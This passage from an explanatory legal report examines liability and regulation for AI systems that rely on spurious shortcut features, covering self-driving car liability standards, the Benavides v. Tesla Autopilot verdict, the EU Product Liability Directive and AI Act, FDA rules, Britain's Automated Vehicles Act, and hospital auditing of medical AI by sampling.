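If the version with few false alarms was available at a reasonable cost, the software as sold is probably defective, even though it is much safer than human drivers. Suppose the retraining costs $30 million and a court values each death avoided at $10 million. Avoiding 15 deaths is then worth $150 million, five times the cost. But if the version with many false alarms was the only alternative, the software as sold is not defective under this test, and the 20 families may receive nothing. The test compares one design with another, so how safely people drive has little effect on the result.

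### A careful human, a comparable algorithm or the whole fleet

Courts and scholars could compare the fleet with a careful human driver, a comparable algorithm, or the fleet's own overall record. These standards give very different results for the same 60 deaths.

| Standard | Question about the crash | Deaths the maker pays for |
|---|---|---|
| Careful human | Would a careful driver have avoided it? | 20 |
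| Comparable algorithm | Would the better retrained version have avoided it? | 18 |
| Fleet's overall record | Does the fleet cause fewer deaths than people? | 0 |

The human standard directly addresses feature mismatch because it makes the manufacturer liable for errors no careful person would make. Jurors can apply it without seeing any code. But it excuses the manufacturer when the car could easily have done better than a person, for example when its lidar detects a pedestrian in complete darkness but its software ignores the signal.

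Marchant and Bazzi, in *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability* (2020), use the Uber crash in Tempe to illustrate this difficulty. They assume that a human driver would probably have hit the woman too, and ask whether making Uber pay would hold automated cars to a higher standard than people. But the NTSB found that an attentive driver could have prevented the crash. The question still applies to crashes that a person couldn't have avoided. Marchant and Bazzi expect claimants to argue in almost any crash that the car should have detected the danger, so manufacturers could face more liability even as crashes become rarer. They cite a 2017 collision between a motorcyclist and a self-driving General Motors car. The police blamed only the motorcyclist, but General Motors settled.

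Comparing the car with another algorithm solves the problem of the ignored lidar signal, but courts must then choose which algorithm to use. If they choose the best one on the market, every other manufacturer's car is defective. If they choose a typical one, they may excuse a fault that the whole industry shares. Shortcuts make this a real danger, because networks trained on similar data tend to pick up the same features. For example, if every company's training pictures show fire engines only from behind, every company's car may miss one parked sideways, and comparing the cars would not reveal the fault.

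The legal scholars Mark Geistfeld and Gerhard Wagner have argued for judging automated systems by their overall performance. This standard gives manufacturers credit for the 60 deaths they prevent, and regulators can measure it without knowing which features a model uses. But an average can hide errors that mainly harm a small group. If most of the 20 easily avoidable deaths were of wheelchair users, because the training data contained almost none, the fleet would still pass. A new fleet would also have to drive hundreds of millions of miles to establish its death rate.

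The best argument for the fleet standard is that liability could slow the spread of a technology that saves lives. Suppose liability for the 20 deaths raises prices, so people use the fleet for only three-quarters of the distance and drive the rest themselves. Total deaths then rise from 60 to 70. But if the same liability also leads the manufacturer to install the better retrained version, the total is about 59. Whether liability saves lives here therefore depends on how much it raises prices and how readily the manufacturer can fix the fault.

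Liability may raise prices only slightly. At the American rate of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause 100 deaths in roughly 8.3 billion miles. If the manufacturer paid $5 million for each of the 20 deaths its cars caused over that distance, the cost would be about 1.2 cents a mile. Large punitive awards, which courts impose to punish and deter, could make that cost much higher.

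The fleet's record is a sensible basis for deciding whether to allow the cars on the road, but the case for the human standard is stronger when deciding compensation. Buyers, who benefit from the safer fleet, can share the cost of the 20 deaths through the price of the cars, while the victims' families can't spread their losses. Comparing the cars with other designs is still necessary to show which faults the manufacturer could have fixed.

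### Benavides v. Tesla

The best-known verdict on a driver-assistance system came from a federal jury in Miami on 1 August 2025. On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with Autopilot on, when he dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car went through a stop sign at about 62 mph and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and badly injuring Dillon Angulo.

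According to the U.S. District Court, the car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the parked Tahoe before the crash, but neither braked nor sounded an alert. In a post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) said that the car had correctly identified the Tahoe as a hazard outside its lane. The detection came from "shadow mode", software that collected data for future features and had no connection to the brakes or steering. The car's emergency braking reacted only to the rear of vehicles in its own lane.

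The claimants argued that Autopilot was defective in three ways. The table gives the main arguments, as Tesla's motion and the court's order describe them.

| Alleged defect | Safer design | Tesla's reply |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers could use Autopilot on roads it wasn't meant for | Block it on those roads, as one Cadillac did | More than 70 models with driver assistance had no such block, and the Cadillac was a hands-free system |
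| Autopilot did too little to keep drivers attentive | Watch the driver with a camera, or lock out inattentive drivers for longer | Only four cars used such cameras, and McGee's hands were on the wheel |
| The car didn't react to the Tahoe | Brake or warn for hazards outside the lane | No car of 2019 could have stopped, and more braking would mean more false alarms |

The evidence on attention was strong. Autopilot had locked McGee out for inattention 23 times in three months, and it had already locked him out once on the day of the crash. After a lockout, he could restore it by stopping, shifting into park and then back into drive. The owner's manual limited the steering feature to highways and limited-access roads, but the car let him use it on a two-lane county road.

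The evidence on braking was less clear. One of the claimants' experts, Mary Cummings, thought that the car had malfunctioned, since it detected the obstacles and did nothing. But she couldn't say whether Autopilot had suppressed the emergency braking or the braking had failed on its own, because the systems depended on each other in ways that outsiders couldn't see. Tesla added that McGee had been pressing the accelerator, and that no ordinary consumer would expect a car to stop while the driver was doing so. McGee had testified that he expected his car to stop for a parked car.

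The jury had to decide whether the car had a defective design or inadequate warnings, whether that had caused the harm, and how to divide the blame. According to *Tesla loses Autopilot wrongful death case in $329 million verdict*, it found that Tesla had sold a vehicle "with a defect that was a legal cause of damage". It assigned 67% of the responsibility to McGee, who had settled separately, and 33% to Tesla. The defect finding doesn't show which theory persuaded the jurors. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) lists the main theories as the lack of limits on where drivers could use Autopilot and the weak checks on their attention.

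The jury set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla owes about $43 million, and added $200 million in punitive damages. In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it (Insurance Journal, February 2026). Tesla has appealed to the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia supported Tesla in a brief of 9 July 2026. The appeal appears to be undecided.

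The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), filed the same day by business groups, argues that the verdict punishes Tesla for adding one safety feature without adding others, and will discourage companies from introducing new ones. It also relies on a Florida statute that directs juries to judge a design by the state of scientific and technical knowledge when the product was made. The statutory argument is a reasonable objection to the braking theory if no car in 2019 could have stopped. It is weaker against the other two theories, because at least one company already limited where its system worked and a few monitored drivers with cameras.

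*Benavides* is therefore weak evidence of how a jury would treat a shortcut, but it is more useful on supervision. The jury held the manufacturer partly responsible even though the driver admitted he should have been watching the road, so a company can't assume that naming a human supervisor will protect it when the supervisor predictably stops paying attention.

### The EU's new Product Liability Directive

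The EU's revised Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) will make claimants' task easier. It covers products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The original text excluded products sold on 9 December itself, but a correction included them, according to Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive*. Older products stay under the 1985 rules, even if they injure someone years from now.

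The directive treats software, including AI systems and cloud software, as a product. American courts have disagreed about whether software sold separately from a device is one. As Covington (2025) explains, liability doesn't depend on fault, and compensation now extends to psychological harm. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. This resembles the consumer-expectations test, but a court decides what the public is entitled to expect, so a company can't lower the standard just by warning its customers.

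The missed-tumour example from the discussion of negligence shows how the rules would work. Suppose the hospital whose model relied on another hospital's marker is in France, and the model came onto the market in 2027.

The patient can sue the developer as the manufacturer, but must prove a defect, an injury and a causal link between them. One missed tumour doesn't prove a defect, since every model misses some. The patient can ask the court to order the developer to disclose evidence, but must first present enough facts to make the claim plausible. A second radiologist's opinion that the tumour was visible might be enough. The developer might then have to hand over its test results for each hospital, which would show whether it had tested the model on images from elsewhere. The court must limit the order to what is necessary and protect trade secrets.

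Disclosure matters because companies hold most of the evidence. In *Benavides*, Tesla told the claimants that some of the crash data didn't exist, and they obtained it only after an independent researcher recovered it. Electrek reports that the judge sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" and "deliberate" violations.

Hogan Lovells' *EU Member States implement Product Liability Directive* notes that courts may also presume a defect, a causal link or both, unless the company proves otherwise. A court must presume a defect if the company withholds relevant evidence that the court ordered it to disclose, if the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if an obvious malfunction caused the injury. A car that drives into a parked fire engine probably has an obvious malfunction, as does a model that clears an X-ray with a large tumour, but missing a faint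 tumour is not an obvious malfunction.

The patient with the faint tumour can use a different presumption. If the technology's complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove the defect or the causal link, the patient only has to show that the defect or link is likely. The directive's preamble gives machine learning as an example of such complexity and says that claimants shouldn't have to explain how an AI system works internally.

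Under the directive, if a product is defective and the injury is typical of that defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the injury. This could reverse the result for the patients in the earlier calculation who had a 37.5% chance of having been harmed by the fault, and who would lose an ordinary American claim. The court could presume that the fault caused each missed tumour. The developer would then have to show that a sound model would also have missed the patient's tumour, for example by running many corrected versions of the model on the same X-ray.

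### The defence of scientific knowledge

A developer can still escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge while the product was under its control. Lawyers call this the development-risk defence. In *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997), the EU's Court of Justice held that the standard is the most advanced knowledge that was accessible, not the industry's usual practice. Tesla's argument that almost no other car had a feature would therefore not be enough for this defence, although it might influence how much safety a court thinks people are entitled to expect.

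The defence would probably fail for the hospital marker, since researchers had described such markers long before 2027. It is more likely to succeed when a shortcut is present at every hospital, because ordinary tests miss it. But researchers have described some of these shortcuts too, including the chest tubes that indicate a collapsed lung, and each new publication makes the defence harder to use.

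Developers also can't base their defence only on what was known at the first sale. If a company can still update a model, it remains responsible for defects that arise from its updates or from its failure to supply updates needed for safety. A developer that learns in 2029 of a shortcut in a model it sold in 2027 therefore has a strong reason to correct it. Member states may restrict or abolish the defence based on what was known, so the same claim could succeed in one country and fail in another.

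### How far member states have got

A directive takes effect through national laws, and all 27 member states must pass theirs by 9 December 2026. Jones Day's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that only about a third had published draft bills by June 2026, and Faegre Drinker's *Transposing the EU's New Product Liability Directive* also found that many countries were making little progress. Drafts still have to get through parliament, so several countries will probably miss the deadline.

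In a country that missed the deadline for adopting the directive, the patient would struggle to use the new rules, because a directive by itself doesn't create obligations for private companies. Courts would have to interpret existing law in line with the directive as far as possible, and the patient might be able to claim compensation from the state for the delay. Northern Ireland must also adopt the rules, as CMS's *Transposition Time* notes, but the rest of the United Kingdom need not.

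### The EU AI Act

Safety regulation is meant to prevent the injuries that give rise to liability. The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, sets duties for "high-risk" systems, including medical AI that needs an outside body's approval. A system that relies on a shortcut could breach several of these duties.

Developers must use training and test data that are relevant and sufficiently representative, and must take account of where people will use the system. They must also check the data for gaps and for biases that could harm health or safety. The system must be appropriately accurate and robust, and must withstand errors in its surroundings. Where relevant, this includes protection against adversarial examples.

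X-rays from two hospitals are a poor basis for a model sold across Europe, so a strict assessor could object to the data before anyone knew about the marker. But the Act doesn't specify a test that would expose a shortcut, and it sets no minimum accuracy or number of outside hospitals. A developer with 100,000 images from two hospitals might call them representative because they include patients of every age and both sexes. Whether assessors find the marker will depend on technical standards and on how closely they look. The melanoma detector that reacted to surgical ink had European approval, though under earlier rules.

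These duties do not apply yet. They were due to apply in August 2026 to systems in listed fields such as hiring and education, and in August 2027 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In May 2026 EU lawmakers agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, partly because the technical standards were late. The delay also affects liability, because courts presume that a product is defective if it breaches a mandatory safety rule. A patient injured in 2027 could not yet rely on the AI Act's data rules to establish that presumption and would have to use existing medical-device law.

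The EU has to take the high-risk duties into account when it writes new rules for approving vehicles, but those duties don't apply directly to cars.

### American rules for devices and hospitals

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most medical AI before sale, usually by asking whether a device is about as safe and effective as one already on the market. This comparison can miss a shortcut that both devices use. In 2021 the FDA, with British and Canadian regulators, published ten principles for medical machine learning. These include using data that represent the intended patients, keeping test sets independent of the training data, and testing how well people and the model perform together.

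Draft FDA guidance from January 2025 recommends data from several clinical sites and separate results for groups of patients and types of equipment. A developer that followed this advice with hospitals outside its training data would probably discover that its model did worse without a marker it had relied on in training, but might miss a shortcut that all the test hospitals shared. The guidance isn't binding, but a developer that ignores it may have trouble getting a device through review.

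The type of FDA review also affects lawsuits. The Supreme Court held in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) that federal law blocks many state-law claims about the design of devices that have passed the FDA's most demanding review. Most medical AI reaches the market by comparison with an older device instead, and makers of devices reviewed this way generally don't have this protection.

Since May 2025, a federal rule against discrimination in health care has required hospitals and other providers that receive federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify decision-support tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability. They must then make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools.

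The rule refers to input variables or factors that measure these characteristics. This wording suits a formula that takes the patient's race as an input, but an X-ray model's only input is an image, from which networks can recognise race. A hospital that only asked the supplier for a list of inputs would find no variable for race. It would have to compare the model's error rates between groups of its own patients. The rule also does not address a shortcut that harms all groups equally, as the metal marker might.

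### Britain's careful and competent driver

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to publish safety principles for automated vehicles. The principles must aim to ensure that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers, and that their use makes British roads safer overall. The government plans to have the full system in force in the second half of 2027.

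The invented fleet clearly meets the second aim, with 60 deaths instead of 100. The first is harder, because the 100 deaths include those caused by drunk, tired and reckless drivers. If careful and competent drivers would have caused 50 deaths over the same distance, the fleet fails. If they would have caused 70, it passes on the total, even though it caused 20 deaths that any driver would have avoided.

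The Act refers to a "level of safety", which suggests an overall comparison. The principles could still require vehicles to handle certain common scenes, such as a pedestrian pushing a bicycle across the road, as well as a careful driver would. These requirements would catch errors that regulators had anticipated. For other errors, the Act relies on supervision after approval. Regulators can investigate an authorised vehicle, fine the company responsible for it, and restrict or withdraw its approval. They could discover a shortcut from a pattern of similar crashes, but only after some of those crashes had happened.

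Under a British Act of 2018, the insurer pays the victim when an automated vehicle causes an accident while driving itself, and can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer. All 60 families could therefore be paid without proving a defect, provided the vehicle had caused the accident. The rule doesn't cover systems that a driver must supervise, such as Autopilot.

### Oversight when people can't see the error

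Many of these rules depend on a person to catch errors that testing misses. Under the AI Act, developers must design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the systems' limits, notice unexpected behaviour, and override or stop them. The Act also mentions automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. Hospitals and other users must assign oversight to trained people.

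An override button may do little for a single image, because a radiologist can't tell from one report that the model was relying on a marker and so may have no reason to press it.

Even when nobody notices individual errors, a hospital can detect them by checking a random sample. Suppose it examines 10,000 X-rays a year, 100 of which show a tumour. The developer promised that the model would find 90 of the tumours, but because of the marker it finds only 60. It also wrongly flags a tenth of the 9,900 images without a tumour. The model therefore clears about 8,950 images, 40 of which contain a tumour. If radiologists fully read 3,000 of the cleared images, chosen at random, and find every tumour in them, they can expect to find about 13. With the promised accuracy, they would expect about three. That difference is too large to be luck, so the hospital would know that the model was failing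 even if nobody knew why.

This check takes a lot of work, but the hospital would need it mainly in the first year and after major updates. Radiologists can do it because they read each sampled image in full, without having to guess which of the model's answers to doubt. An oversight rule would have to require the check explicitly, because a hospital could otherwise comply by asking a busy radiologist to approve every report.

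Sampling doesn't work for a tool such as CXR Lung-Risk, because there may be no tumour yet for a second reader to find. The hospital would have to follow its patients for years and compare the predictions with what happened to them. By then the developer may have replaced the model several times.
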